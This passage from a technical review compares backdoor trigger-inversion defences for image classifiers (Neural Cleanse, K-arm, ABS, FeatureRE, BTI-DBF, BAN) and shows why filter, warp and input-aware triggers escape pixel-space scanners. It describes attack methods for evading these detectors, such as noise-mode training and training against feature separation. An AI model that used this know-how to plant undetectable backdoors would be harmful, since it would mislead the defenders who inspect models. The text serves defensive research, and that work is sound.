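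The distinction matters especially for *UNICORN*, because its search uses one mask on the transformed image and another on the activations. From here on, "internal features" means the activations of the inspected model, and "transformed space" means the coordinates that φ produces. Visible attributes are called by their own names, such as style, makeup or warp. "Feature space" refers only to *UNICORN*'s third class, which has that name.

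### Extent, dependence on the image and visibility

Triggers outside pixel space often cover the whole image, change it in a way that depends on its content, and are hard to see. These properties are separate, and most of the attacks have only one or two of them:

| Trigger | Extent | Does the pattern depend on the image? | Can people see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Small area | No | Easily |
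| Blended picture | Part or all of the image | No | Easily in tests |
| Sinusoidal stripes | Whole image | No | Easily |
| Photo filter | Whole image | Yes, through one fixed rule | Usually |
| Sunset style (DFST) | Whole image | Yes, through one fixed network | Disputed |
| Makeup | Parts of the face | Yes | Yes, but it is meant to look natural |
| Small warp (WaNet) | Whole image | Yes, through one fixed warp | With some difficulty |
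| Reduced colour depth (BppAttack) | Whole image | Yes, through one fixed rule | Hardly at all |
| Input-aware | Depends on the mask | Yes, with a new trigger each time | Often |
| Hidden message (ISSBA) | Whole image | Yes, with new noise each time | Hardly, according to its authors |

Whether a trigger is pixel-space depends only on the third column, not on how much of the image the trigger covers. Blend and SIG both cover the whole image, yet in the *UNICORN* experiments the triggers that Neural Cleanse recovered for them worked on about 90% of new images, nearly as many as the trigger it recovered for the small yellow patch.

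The last column rests on uneven evidence. The best of it comes from two similar tests, one in *WaNet* and one in *BppAttack*. In the second, Wang, Zhai and Ma took 25 traffic-sign images, made a triggered copy of each and asked 40 people to tell the triggered images from the clean ones. The figures below are the percentages of wrong answers over both kinds of image, so pure guessing would give about 50%:

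| Trigger | Test in *WaNet* | Test in *BppAttack* |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Blended picture | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| Sinusoidal stripes | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Artificial reflection | 7.7% | 9.8% |
| Small warp | 28.0% | 30.9% |
| Reduced colour depth | not included | 49.4% |

The two tests agree closely on the attacks they share. People did no better than chance with reduced colour depth, but they recognised most of the warped images, so the word "imperceptible" in *WaNet*'s subtitle is too strong. These results are for small pictures of traffic signs. Sun and colleagues argue that people notice even slight alterations to a face, so a warp that goes unseen on a speed-limit sign might be noticed on a portrait.

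Neither test included DFST. Cheng and colleagues say that humans can hardly tell when an image carries the DFST trigger, whereas Wang, Zhai and Ma call both DFST and photo filters obvious to a human inspector. They may have different situations in mind, since a sunset photograph raises no suspicion on its own but is obviously altered when compared with the original.

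## Why a pixel-space search misses these triggers

Methods that recover a small yellow patch almost every time do much worse on filters, warps and reduced colour depth. In *UNICORN*, Wang and colleagues ran the four methods that they had compared on the patch against seven other kinds of backdoor as well. Every planted trigger had an ASR above 95%. ASR-Inv was 89% to 95% for the patch, and the other backdoors gave these values:

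| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | K-arm | TABOR | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended picture | 90.75% | 88.24% | 90.32% | 91.74% |
| Sinusoidal stripes | 89.69% | 91.32% | 86.93% | 89.33% |
| 1977 filter | 63.63% | 65.28% | 68.69% | 69.94% |
| Kelvin filter | 67.46% | 63.54% | 65.02% | 67.24% |
| Moon filter | 73.93% | 72.93% | 68.01% | 70.87% |
| Small warp (WaNet) | 61.90% | 62.50% | 64.86% | 62.06% |
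| Reduced colour depth (BppAttack) | 55.83% | 59.84% | 49.01% | 60.18% |

The blended picture and the stripes are nearly as easy to detect as the patch, but no method scores above 74% on the five triggers outside pixel space.

This drop may occur because the penalty on mask size rules out the planted trigger, or because the mask-and-pattern formula cannot express it. The search may also find some other patch that fools the model, or its gradients may not lead towards the trigger at all. The numerical examples below are calculated from the formula, not taken from experiments, and use pixel values between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

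### The penalty on size

Suppose the trigger is a pale tint that turns every colour value x into 0.7x + 0.27. The formula reproduces it exactly, with m = 0.3 and t = 0.9 at every position:

(1 − 0.3)x + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.7x + 0.27

So the tint is a pixel-space trigger, but on a 32 by 32 image its mask adds up to 0.3 × 1,024, or about 307, compared with 9 for the yellow square. If a patch whose mask adds up to 60 also sends the clean samples to "truck", the patch will score better in the search because its penalty is about a fifth as large.

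A tint a third as strong would reduce the mask to 0.1 everywhere and its size to 102, but the model may not respond to a tint that faint. Counting changed pixels instead of adding up mask values doesn't help, since even the faintest tint changes all 1,024 pixels.

Mask size also matters when the defender compares the labels. The tint's mask is 30% of the largest possible size, well above the roughly 19% at which Neural Cleanse stopped flagging white squares on traffic signs. Even if the search found the tint, the defender would probably not flag its label.

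Still, trigger size can't explain most of the drop in the table. The sinusoidal stripes need a mask of about 0.16 everywhere, which adds up to roughly 160, yet the recovered triggers worked on 87% to 91% of new images. (These may not have looked like stripes, since a smaller pattern may also have worked, as it did for the watermark in the *Neural Cleanse* experiments.) So the search can find an effective trigger even when the original is large. *UNICORN* doesn't show whether the scanners would have flagged those models, because the only pixel-space backdoor in its detection test was the yellow patch.

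### Changes that the formula cannot make

For one colour channel at one position, the formula turns an old value v into (1 − m)v + mt. With m and t fixed, this is a straight line whose slope lies between 0 and 1. The new value can depend only on the old value in the same place, and if two images differ there, the formula can shrink the difference but never increase it. Most of the triggers outside pixel space break one of these rules:

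- **Higher contrast.** A stretch with slope 1.5 around the midpoint turns x into 1.5x − 0.25. The values 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.35 and 0.65, so the gap between them grows from 0.2 to 0.3. The formula would need m = −0.5, and a mask can't be negative. If the values at a position average 0.5 over the clean samples, the best least-squares fit is m = 0, which doesn't change the image at all.
- **Greyscale.** The usual conversion replaces red, green and blue with 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B. A green pixel (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) then has a red value of 0.43, while a dark grey pixel (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) keeps its red value of 0.2. Both started with the same red value, so no formula that looks at red alone can produce both results.
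- **A warp.** On the 0-to-255 scale, a half-pixel shift to the right turns a value of 100 into 120 if the neighbour on that side is 140, but into 80 if the neighbour is 60. The old value and the position are the same in both cases.
- **Fewer colours.** With 5 bits per colour, the values 100 and 103 end up more than 8 apart, while all values between 99 and 102 become the same. A single mask value can't do both.

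Input-aware triggers don't fit the formula either, because the pattern changes with every image. A pixel-space search looks for one pattern that works on all images, and the attacker trained the model to disregard such a pattern.

The fairest test of this explanation compares the filters with the blended picture and the stripes. In *UNICORN*, all of these backdoors come from poisoning 5% of the training data, and all of the triggers can change almost the whole image. They differ mainly in that one fixed mask and pattern can describe the blended picture and, approximately, the stripes, but not the filters. ASR-Inv is 87% to 92% for the blended picture and the stripes, and 64% to 74% for the filters. It is even lower for WaNet and BppAttack, but in those attacks the attacker also controls the training procedure, so the trigger's form may not be the only reason.

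Wang and colleagues also tried to improve the search without changing the formula. They added a requirement to Neural Cleanse, called disentanglement, that the features carrying the backdoor must determine the output regardless of the other features. On models with the 1977 filter, ASR-Inv rose from 63.63% to 70.35% and detection accuracy from 52.5% to 55.0%, which is one more correct answer in 40. These small gains left the results far below those for pixel-space triggers.

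A pixel-space search can sometimes catch a model trained on warped images. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran first trained their models by ordinary data poisoning with such images. The attack worked, but Neural Cleanse detected the models. The trigger it recovered for "airplane" on CIFAR-10 was a scattering of dots, much smaller than the trigger it recovered for the same label from a clean model. Nguyen and Tran concluded that the network had learned small pixel-level traces left by the warping rather than the warp itself.

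Warping backdoors got past Neural Cleanse only when training included a "noise mode". About 10% of the training images carried the chosen warp and the target label, while another 20% carried a randomly altered warp and kept their correct label. Traces of warping alone no longer predicted the target label, so the model had to learn the particular warp. The trigger function was the same with and without noise mode, and only what the model learned changed. A fixed pattern can therefore expose a backdoor even when it can't reproduce the attacker's trigger, as long as it activates the cue the model relies on.

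### Substitute triggers

When the planted trigger is out of reach, the search still returns something else that produces the candidate label, at least on some images.

In *WaNet*, Neural Cleanse recovered similar patterns for the label "airplane" from a clean CIFAR-10 model and from a backdoored one trained with the noise mode. The clean model's pattern was an airplane-like shape large enough to overwrite the content of any image. Nguyen and Tran report that the anomaly index of their backdoored models stayed below the threshold of 2 on all four datasets they tried (handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and faces). On the digits and CIFAR-10, it was even lower than for the clean models.

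In *MakeupAttack*, Sun and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on face-recognition models, some backdoored with an 8 by 8 white square and others with a makeup style. The recovered masks had a size below 40 for the square and above 160 for the makeup. They conclude that their attack bypasses Neural Cleanse, but they computed masks only for the true target label. Without masks for the other labels, they could not compute an anomaly index, and a mask size of 160 might still be unusually small.

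The makeup result is better evidence of substitution. Sun and colleagues used images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a mask of size 160 is only about 0.3% of the largest possible size. Makeup on the lips, skin and eyes changes far more of the picture, so if the masks were anywhere near 160, the search had found some smaller trigger. They say the search mostly optimised for facial features and missed the makeup pattern.

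The success rates of 49% to 74% in *UNICORN* are hard to interpret because a substitute trigger may work fairly often. The search may have partly recovered the filter or warp, or the rates may have little to do with the backdoor. For one pair of classes in a clean CIFAR-10 model, Tao and colleagues found that the trigger from Neural Cleanse had a success rate of 66%, about the same as *UNICORN* reports for the 1977 filter.

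The TrojAI final report describes the same difficulty in object detectors, which locate and label several things in one picture. According to Reese and colleagues, patches can fool normally trained detectors more than 50% of the time, while the triggers one team recovered from backdoored detectors often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. The team's scanner, ODSCAN, therefore also uses the detector's confidence in each box to tell such patches from triggers.

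The small number of clean samples may add to the problem. If Neural Cleanse reached its usual 99% on the roughly 100 images used for the search in the *UNICORN* test, its success rate fell by about a third on new images, which would mean the search found a pattern suited to those particular photographs. Wang and colleagues don't report the success rate on the search images, so this is a guess.

Substitutes also cause false alarms on clean models, and a TrojAI team built a check for this called Ex-Ray. Reese and colleagues describe how it works for a trigger that turns frogs into trucks:

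1. Find the smallest set of neurons in a hidden layer for which swapping activations between frog and truck images also swaps their labels, in both directions. These neurons represent the ordinary difference between the two classes.
2. Do the same for frogs without the trigger and frogs with it.
3. If the two sets overlap substantially, dismiss the trigger as a natural one.

Adding Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%, that of ABS by 17% to 41%, and that of another team's scanner by 2% to 15%. Ex-Ray can show that a recovered trigger is only a substitute, but it can't recover the filter the search missed.

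A substitute trigger is also of little use for repair, because retraining on it teaches the model to ignore a patch that the attacker never planned to use.

### Gradients around the trigger

A gradient search relies on an incomplete trigger having some effect on the model's output. Suppose three of the nine yellow pixels raise the probability of "truck" from 1% to 10%. The search can place those three and continue from there. But if the model responds only when all nine pixels are present in the right shade, placing three changes nothing, and the gradient doesn't guide the search toward the full trigger.

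Backdoored models often have a low change rate around triggered images, meaning that the output changes slowly as the image moves away from the trigger. Images that only approximate the trigger then also produce the target label, so a gradient search has a large area to find. TrojAI work reported by Reese and colleagues found that an attacker can alter the model's response around the trigger so that gradient-based methods fail while the backdoor keeps working.

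This weakness also affects ordinary patches. ODSCAN, from a TrojAI team, reports that several advanced attacks on object detectors train the model to respond only to one precise patch, so a scanner that doesn't recover its exact form misses the backdoor. Even without such training, the search can be slow to find the right label. Reese and colleagues show K-arm's progress on two backdoored models from the competition. In one, the target label had the smallest mask after the first round of optimisation. In the other, its mask stayed larger than those of many other labels until the fifth round.

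There is little direct evidence that gradients are the main obstacle for filters. In *UNICORN*, Wang and colleagues say that backdoors with pixel-space triggers are more "accurate" than others, meaning that the model is less likely to respond to a trigger that is merely similar to the real one. They give no measurements, but if they are right, an approximate search should work better on filter backdoors than on pixel-space ones.

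It is less clear why a pixel-space search misses WaNet. Its noise mode trains the model to give the correct label when the warp is slightly wrong, which removes the pixel-level traces and probably also narrows the range of triggers that work. Nguyen and Tran credit only the first effect, but their experiment changes both at once, so it can't show how much each contributes. If the narrower range matters, a search that uses a formula for warps could still have trouble finding the right warp.

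### How many backdoored models the scanners flag

A poor reconstruction could still be enough to reveal that something is wrong with a model. Two papers tested this on CIFAR-10 and ResNet18, with 20 backdoored models for each attack and 20 clean ones. One is *UNICORN*. The other is *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, in which Wang and colleagues also tested ABS and DeepInspect, a method from 2019 that trains a neural network to generate the trigger. All six methods flagged at least 18 of the 20 models with a patch backdoor. The other results were much worse:

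| Method | Filter models flagged, of 20 | WaNet models flagged, of 20 | Input-aware models flagged, of 20 | Clean models flagged, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 2 | 8 | not tested | 1 |
| K-arm | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| TABOR | 5 | 3 | accuracy at chance | 3 |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 | 9 | not tested | 1 |
| ABS | 13 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepInspect | 6 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

On the 1977 filter, the four methods in *UNICORN* had accuracies between 50% and 57.5%, where random guessing would average 50% because half the models were clean. K-arm, which made no errors on patches, flagged none of the models backdoored with the filter. Neural Cleanse flagged two of them, but it also flagged one clean model.

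ABS is an exception. It flagged 13 of the 20 filter models with no false alarms, for an accuracy of 83%. It may have done better on filters because its first step, the search for compromised neurons, requires no assumption about what the trigger looks like. However, it still missed 17 of the 20 input-aware backdoors.

The input-aware results also help separate the effect of a trigger's size from that of its form. These triggers need not be large, yet none of the four methods tested on them flagged more than a few models, and TABOR's accuracy was 50%. ABS, DeepInspect and K-arm were worse at detecting a small trigger that changes from image to image than a warp of the whole picture.

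The two papers are not independent. *UNICORN* shares all four of its authors with the earlier paper, and K-arm's counts for patches, filters and WaNet are the same in both. The authors were also comparing older methods with their own, which flagged at least 18 of the 20 models for each of the filter and WaNet attacks. Wang and colleagues ran the older methods with the default settings from the original papers, so careful tuning might narrow the gap, though a method that flagged none of the filter models would have to improve a lot to be useful.

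### Why many WaNet models still get caught

The failure is arguably only partial, because several pixel-space methods flag 8 or 9 of the 20 WaNet models. These detections are more than luck. K-arm, for example, flagged nine backdoored models and no clean ones, and nine flags placed at random on the 40 models would all land on backdoored ones only about once in 1,600 tries.

The result also holds on other datasets. Wang and colleagues repeated the WaNet test on handwritten digits and traffic signs, with ten backdoored and ten clean models each. Adding up all three datasets gives these totals:

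| Method | WaNet models flagged, of 40 | Clean models flagged, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| ABS | 23 | 2 |
| DeepInspect | 20 | 3 |
| K-arm | 18 | 0 |

TABOR did worse, with accuracies of 55% on the digits and 50% on the traffic signs.

Nguyen and Tran's claim that WaNet passes Neural Cleanse doesn't contradict these numbers, since 12 of the 20 WaNet models in *UNICORN* also passed. Nguyen and Tran's experiment without the noise mode suggests why Neural Cleanse might flag other WaNet models. Some models may learn pixel-level traces of the warp as well as the warp itself, and a fixed pattern can exploit those traces. Neither detection paper examined the flagged models to check this.

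K-arm is worth running because it catches almost half of the WaNet models with no false alarms, which makes a flag strong evidence of a backdoor. A pass is much weaker evidence that a model is clean. Of the 31 CIFAR-10 models that passed K-arm in the WaNet test, 11 had a backdoor, so a pass lowers the chance of a backdoor only from 50% to 35%. For the filter, the chance stays at 50%.

Detecting a backdoored model is also easier than recovering its trigger. The triggers that K-arm found for WaNet worked on 62.50% of new images, whereas the planted warp worked on more than 95%. A defender can use these triggers as evidence to reject a model, but they would be a poor basis for retraining it or filtering out warped images.

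### What TrojAI adds

TrojAI's judgement that inversion was arguably its most successful approach may seem hard to square with these results. However, the programme used the term for a much wider range of methods. Reese and colleagues divide them into three families:

- Input-based methods use gradients to change clean inputs directly, as Neural Cleanse does. They can find candidate triggers quickly, but they may struggle with complex triggers or those that depend on high-level features, and the reconstruction can then be incomplete or wrong.
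- Neuron-based methods first identify neurons that switch the output to the target class and then look for an input that activates them. This is more precise, but it takes a lot of computation on large models.
- Representation-based methods constrain the search with the model's internal features. They can handle more complex triggers but may not transfer well between architectures.

The teams also put considerable work into adapting their methods to each kind of model, and some had help that an ordinary defender lacks. For example, the detector built on Hu and colleagues' search passes the shape, colour and success rate of the recovered triggers to a second neural network, which decides whether the model has a backdoor. That network is trained on models already known to be clean or backdoored. Reese and colleagues report that its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the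 number of these training models.

A search can work well when its assumptions match the attack, as ODSCAN does in object detection. It looks only for polygon-shaped patches and concentrates on the boxes where the target class is gaining confidence. On 594 detectors, about half of them backdoored, its average accuracy was 94%, compared with 61% for methods adapted from image classification. It was also fast enough for the competition, which allowed ten minutes per model in one round, while several existing scanners, including ABS and Neural Cleanse, needed 50 hours on average.

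The team looked only for patches because object detectors are mostly used in the physical world, where an attacker can stick a patch on an object but can't easily apply a filter to the whole scene. This reasoning holds only if the attacker has no access to the digital image. Nguyen and Tran showed 50 clean and 50 warped pictures on a screen and photographed them with a phone. Their classifier still labelled 98% of the clean pictures correctly, and the backdoor worked on 96% of the warped ones. The warp still worked after being photographed, but they had to apply it to the digital picture first.

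## Using the model's internal features to constrain the search

A single mask and pattern can't describe a filter or a warp, but a neural network that edits images can. A defender could replace the pixel formula with such a network and train it until the inspected model labels every edited picture "truck". However, an unconstrained network can fool almost any model, either by painting a truck over the original picture or by turning the picture into an adversarial example. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested UNICORN and found that its default settings constrained the search so little that it fooled every model, including the clean ones.

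Pixel-space methods avoid this by requiring a small mask, but that also rules out filters. A search with a free network needs a different constraint that a planted filter meets and an adversarial example usually doesn't. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, by Wang and colleagues, proposes FeatureRE, which derives this constraint from the model's internal features.

### Why the trigger's features should decide the output

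A trigger works on nearly every image, so the model labels a frog, a ship and a horse all as trucks. Without the trigger, the model tells the three apart, which means its hidden layers hold different activations for them. When the trigger is present, something in those layers must outweigh the activations from the frog or the ship. Wang and colleagues claim that the same small group of neurons does this on every image, with about the same activations each time.

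Cut the model into h and g as before, so that M(x) = g(h(x)). Let the mask m now mark neurons instead of pixels, and let the pattern t hold their activations. The claim is that for every clean image x

g((1 − m) ⊙ h(x) + m ⊙ t) = target label

This applies the Neural Cleanse formula to activations and puts the disentanglement condition into symbols. Wang and colleagues call the backdoor features and the remaining ones orthogonal, because changing one group does not affect what the other does. (UNICORN later turns the condition into a loss.)

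In the earlier three-neuron layer, the clean frog has activations (0.8, 0.1, 0), and the yellow square raises the third to 5. Suppose g computes the frog score as four times the first activation, and the truck score as the second plus twice the third. The clean frog then scores 3.2 for "frog" and 0.1 for "truck". Raising the third activation to 5 increases the truck score to 10.1. A ship with activations (0.1, 0.9, 0) would get a truck score of 10.9 after the same change. As long as no other class can score 10, raising the third activation to 5 makes the model classify every image as a truck.

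A trigger can have a high success rate without acting through one fixed group of neurons. A network could respond to the third neuron for images of frogs and to the first for images of ships. The trigger would work on both, but no single mask and pattern would describe it. Experiments are needed to determine whether real backdoored models behave like the simple example.

Wang and colleagues looked at the last convolutional layer of ResNet18 models with six kinds of backdoor. They plotted each image's features on three axes. Two were the main directions in which clean images vary. The third was the activation of the 3% of neurons that mattered most to the backdoor according to SHAP, a technique for dividing credit for a network's output among its parts. Most triggered images had similar values on the third axis, and clean images did not. However, the researchers had picked those neurons for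 their response to the trigger, so some separation was inevitable.

Results from different layers are better evidence. When the model was split at the ninth convolutional layer, FeatureRE classified 86.5% of models correctly, averaged over four attacks. The average rose steadily with depth, to 94.75% at the last convolutional layer. Wang and colleagues explain this by citing earlier findings that deeper layers separate features more cleanly. The architecture probably helps too, because in ResNet18 little more than an average and one linear layer follow the last convolution. Each class score is therefore close to a weighted sum of activations, and a group of neurons that contributes enough to the "truck" score determines the prediction regardless of the other neurons.

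### How FeatureRE searches

FeatureRE's trigger function F is a U-Net, a network that takes an image and returns one of the same size. The search trains F together with a mask m over the activations of the last convolutional layer. The pattern t is the average of m ⊙ h(F(x)) over the clean samples rather than a free variable, so its values have to come from images that F produces.

Without this link, the search could not distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, because overwriting enough activations with large enough values would make a clean model output "truck" too. Limiting the values would not help much, because activations have no natural range like the 0 to 255 of a pixel, and rescaling a network's weights can change its activations without changing its outputs.

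The mask and pattern define a set of feature vectors,

H = {a : m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t}

which contains every vector a that agrees with t at the masked neurons and has any values elsewhere. Wang and colleagues call this set a hyperplane. Strictly, a hyperplane fixes only one condition, whereas H fixes one for each masked neuron. In a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 the layer has 8,192 activations, and the default mask may cover 5% of them, or about 410. The other 7,782 or so can take any value, and the model should still answer "truck".

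The search minimises the cross-entropy between the candidate label and the output of g on the mixed features, (1 − m) ⊙ h(x) + m ⊙ t, within three bounds:

- F(x) must stay close to x. The mean squared difference may not exceed 0.15, measured after the usual rescaling of the pixel values. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, that allows a change of about 20 on the 0-to-255 scale. The yellow square painted over black comes to about 0.145, just inside the limit.
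- The masked activations must be nearly the same for all edited images, with a standard deviation of at most 0.25. This forces the edited images to lie close to H.
- The mask may cover at most 5% of the activations. A mask over the whole layer would satisfy the formula trivially, since no remaining features would be left to disagree.

One run for a pair of source and target classes goes as follows:

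1. Draw a batch of clean samples from the source class and compute their features, along with those of the edited versions.
2. Compute the loss on the mixed features. If the edited images differ too much from the originals, or their masked activations vary too much, add a penalty.
3. Update the weights of F, leaving the inspected model and the mask unchanged.
4. Compute the loss again, this time with a penalty if the mask is too large, and update the mask.
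5. Repeat for up to 400 rounds, adjusting the penalties along the way as Neural Cleanse does.
6. Flag the pair if more than 80% of the mixed feature vectors receive the target label.

CIFAR-10 has 90 such pairs, so Wang and colleagues use the scheduler from K-arm to concentrate on the promising ones. A scan takes about nine minutes for a CIFAR-10 model and two and a half hours for one trained on 200 ImageNet classes.

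The test in step 6 uses features that the search has spliced together, not the edited images, so F could pass without producing a single image that the model labels "truck". Wang and colleagues also use a separate check to distinguish planted triggers from universal adversarial patterns, which fool a clean model on most images. Much like Ex-Ray, this check compares feature differences in both directions. The method therefore doesn't rely on the feature bounds alone to prevent false alarms, and the paper doesn't report how the method performs without the check.

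### What FeatureRE achieves

Wang and colleagues tested FeatureRE, ABS, DeepInspect, TABOR and K-arm on the same CIFAR-10 models. FeatureRE's detection accuracy was 98% for patches, 93% for filters, 93% for WaNet and 95% for input-aware triggers. It used ten clean samples per class and wrongly flagged one of the 20 clean models for each trigger type.

The method also worked in a few settings further from the original example. It detected four of five ImageNet models with hidden-message triggers (ISSBA) and flagged none of five clean ones. When each class had its own target label, accuracy was 90%. It was lowest, at 85%, for a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels. Wang and colleagues suspect that benign and backdoor features mix more in those models. Accuracy also fell sharply with fewer than ten clean samples per class.

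FeatureRE removes a backdoor without retraining by reversing the sign of every activation under the recovered mask and leaving the others alone. The average ASR fell from 96.76% to 0.26% across WaNet models on three datasets and filter and input-aware models on CIFAR-10. Benign accuracy dropped by at most 0.6 points, with the largest drop on the traffic-sign dataset. Two established repair methods brought the average ASR down to 40.14% and 7.29% and reduced accuracy more. The mask has to be big enough, since the WaNet trigger still worked on 57.75% of images when the mask covered only 1% of the activations.

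That result supports disentanglement more directly than the plots do. If the backdoor used neurons that the model also needed to recognise frogs and ships, reversing them should have hurt benign accuracy.

### Training a backdoor against the separation

An attacker who controls training can try to prevent this separation. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the training objective that discouraged the model from keeping backdoor and benign features apart. FeatureRE's accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Benign accuracy also dropped, from 94.34% to 87.36%, and ASR fell from 99.98% to 93.67%. Wang and colleagues argue that a model that mixes the two kinds of features must do worse on clean images, triggered images or both.

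One experiment can't establish that, because it tested only one way of blurring the features with a patch trigger, and a better attack may sacrifice less performance. Another result suggests that the attack need not reduce benign accuracy. In *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 model with Adap-Blended, an attack designed to reduce the separation. Its accuracy on clean images was 94.68%, slightly higher than that of their model with an ordinary blended trigger, but its ASR was 81.46% instead of 97.31%. The lower ASR may not matter to an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly.

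FeatureRE also did worse in other hands, even on ordinary attacks. In *BAN*, Xu and colleagues could not get the default bounds to work on patch backdoors. They loosened them, raising the limit on the standard deviation to 1.2 and the mask to 6% of the activations. The table shows how many models FeatureRE flagged out of 20:

| Models | Original test, ResNet18 | *BAN*, ResNet18 | *BAN*, VGG16 | *BAN*, DenseNet121 |
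|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 20 | 14 | 13 | 19 |
| Small warp (WaNet) | 18 | 15 | 12 | 20 |
| Input-aware | 19 | 15 | 8 | 14 |
| Reduced colour depth (BppAttack) | not tested | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The most likely reason for the gap is that suitable bounds depend on how the model was trained. A shortage of data doesn't explain it, because the *BAN* test used 50 clean samples per class rather than ten. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy stayed stable when they varied each bound, but on their own models. They also report 90% accuracy for input-aware triggers on VGG16, another standard image network, while the counts in the table give 62.5%. A defender with one suspicious model and no labelled examples cannot tune the bounds.

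### Isolating the benign features first

FeatureRE looks for backdoor features without any triggered images. The defender does have clean images, so it may be easier to identify the features the model uses for those and treat the rest as suspect. Xu and colleagues take this approach in BTI-DBF (backdoor trigger inversion via decoupling benign features).

BTI-DBF also places a mask over the last convolutional layer, but here a value of 1 marks a benign feature. For clean images x with correct labels y, it looks for the m that minimises the sum of

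ℓ(g(h(x) ⊙ m), y) − ℓ(g(h(x) ⊙ (1 − m)), y)

where ℓ is again the cross-entropy. The first term is small when the selected features are enough to recognise the frog. Because of the minus sign, the search also tries to make the other term large, so the features left over should give the wrong answer.

With the mask fixed, BTI-DBF trains a U-Net, G, to edit the images. G should leave the benign features as they are and change the others as much as possible:

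minimise ‖(h(x) − h(G(x))) ⊙ m‖ − ‖(h(x) − h(G(x))) ⊙ (1 − m)‖

The edited image must also stay within a fixed distance of the original.

Neither formula contains a target label, so the defender doesn't need to scan all the classes. The defender runs G on the clean samples, feeds the results to the model and sees which label comes up most often. On CIFAR-10 this took about 60 seconds, less than a twentieth of the time UNICORN took. The speed advantage grows with the number of classes.

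To test the method, Xu and colleagues trained ten models for each attack, ran every search five times per model and counted how often it identified the right target label. Pure guessing would be right about 10% of the time. They also tried BTI-DBF without its benign mask, so that G simply changed all features as much as it could:

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | BTI-DBF | BTI-DBF without the mask |
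|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 82% | 100% | 68% |
| Blended noise | 100% | 92% | 100% | 42% |
| Patch, correctly labelled poison | 100% | 88% | 100% | 58% |
| Small warp (WaNet) | 16% | 18% | 100% | 24% |
| Input-aware | 18% | 22% | 100% | 22% |
| Reduced colour depth (BppAttack) | 16% | 16% | 98% | 44% |

The last column shows that, with the same generator and the same limit on visible change, the method usually picks the wrong label on WaNet and input-aware models unless it first separates the features. The choice of layer matters at least as much as it does for FeatureRE. For input-aware triggers, BTI-DBF found the target in 16% of trials when it used the fifteenth layer and in 100% when it used the last layer.

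FeatureRE's 18% on WaNet seems to contradict the 93% detection accuracy reported in its own paper. The spliced features probably explain part of the discrepancy. Xu and colleagues judged each method by the images its generator produced, whereas FeatureRE only requires the mixed features to reach the target label. Their repair experiments fit this explanation. Reversing the neurons under FeatureRE's mask cut WaNet's ASR from 99.59% to 0.02%, so the mask included important neurons even though the edited images rarely revealed the target. On BppAttack, however, the same repair left the ASR at 100%.

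BTI-DBF repairs a model by retraining it on the edited images with their correct labels. It alternates between this retraining and rebuilding the generator for five rounds. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet, this brought every attack success rate below 10% and lowered benign accuracy by less than five points. A variant leaves the model unchanged and trains another U-Net to approximately invert the generator, then uses that U-Net to clean each image before it reaches the model.

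The method requires more data than FeatureRE. It normally uses 5% of the training images (2,500 for CIFAR-10), although Xu and colleagues report promising results with 1%. Their main experiments also assume that the model has a backdoor, so they test whether the method can identify the target rather than whether it can detect that a model is backdoored.

### BAN's objection

In *BAN*, Xu and colleagues argue that BTI-DBF's mask can meet its objective without separating anything. If every entry of m is 1, the first loss term uses all the features and is as low as the model allows, while the second term gets only zeros. The final layer can do little better with zeros than give all ten classes the same probability, which makes the second loss about 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10. A mask of all ones therefore already combines a low first loss with a fairly high second one, and the search would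 improve on it only if the leftover features pushed the model strongly towards a wrong label.

They measured this drift on a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor, where the mask values added up to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192. Adding a penalty λ|m| to the objective, as Neural Cleanse does for pixels, reduced the sum to 2,259.

The repair changes how many models BTI-DBF flags. These are the counts out of 20 ResNet18 models for each row:

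| Models | BTI-DBF | BTI-DBF with the penalty | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 5 | 18 | 20 |
| Blended noise | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| Small warp (WaNet) | 7 | 18 | 20 |
| Input-aware | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Reduced colour depth (BppAttack) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The patch and blended results fit the objection well. The mask was nearly full without the penalty, and adding the penalty shrank it to about a quarter of its maximum and improved detection a lot. WaNet fits less well, because the penalty reduced the mask's sum only from 7,703 to 7,401, yet the number of flagged models rose from 7 to 18. For input-aware triggers and BppAttack, the mask stayed nearly full with or without the penalty, and BTI-DBF flagged almost every model either way.

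Xu and colleagues conclude that these more advanced attacks leave prominent backdoor features, which a small leftover part of the layer can carry, while a patch leaves weaker ones. The losses only partly support this. On BppAttack, the leftover features gave a loss of 2.80, clearly worse than giving every class equal probability. On WaNet and input-aware models, the losses were 2.34 and 2.25, about what empty features would give. We can't tell from these losses alone whether the mask isolated the backdoor or discarded almost nothing.

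The size of the penalty, λ, also has to be chosen carefully. In one example on CIFAR-10, the mask values added up to 7,898 with λ = 0.7, to 597 with λ = 0.8 and to 22 with λ = 0.9. At 0.8, the model recognised the images better from the supposedly suspicious features than from the benign ones. Xu and colleagues chose 0.75 by watching the size of the mask, without using knowledge of the backdoor, but that value lies in the middle of the sudden drop.

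BAN itself does not depend on the mask alone. The name stands for "backdoors activated by adversarial neuron noise", and the method exploits the way a backdoored model fails when someone disturbs its weights:

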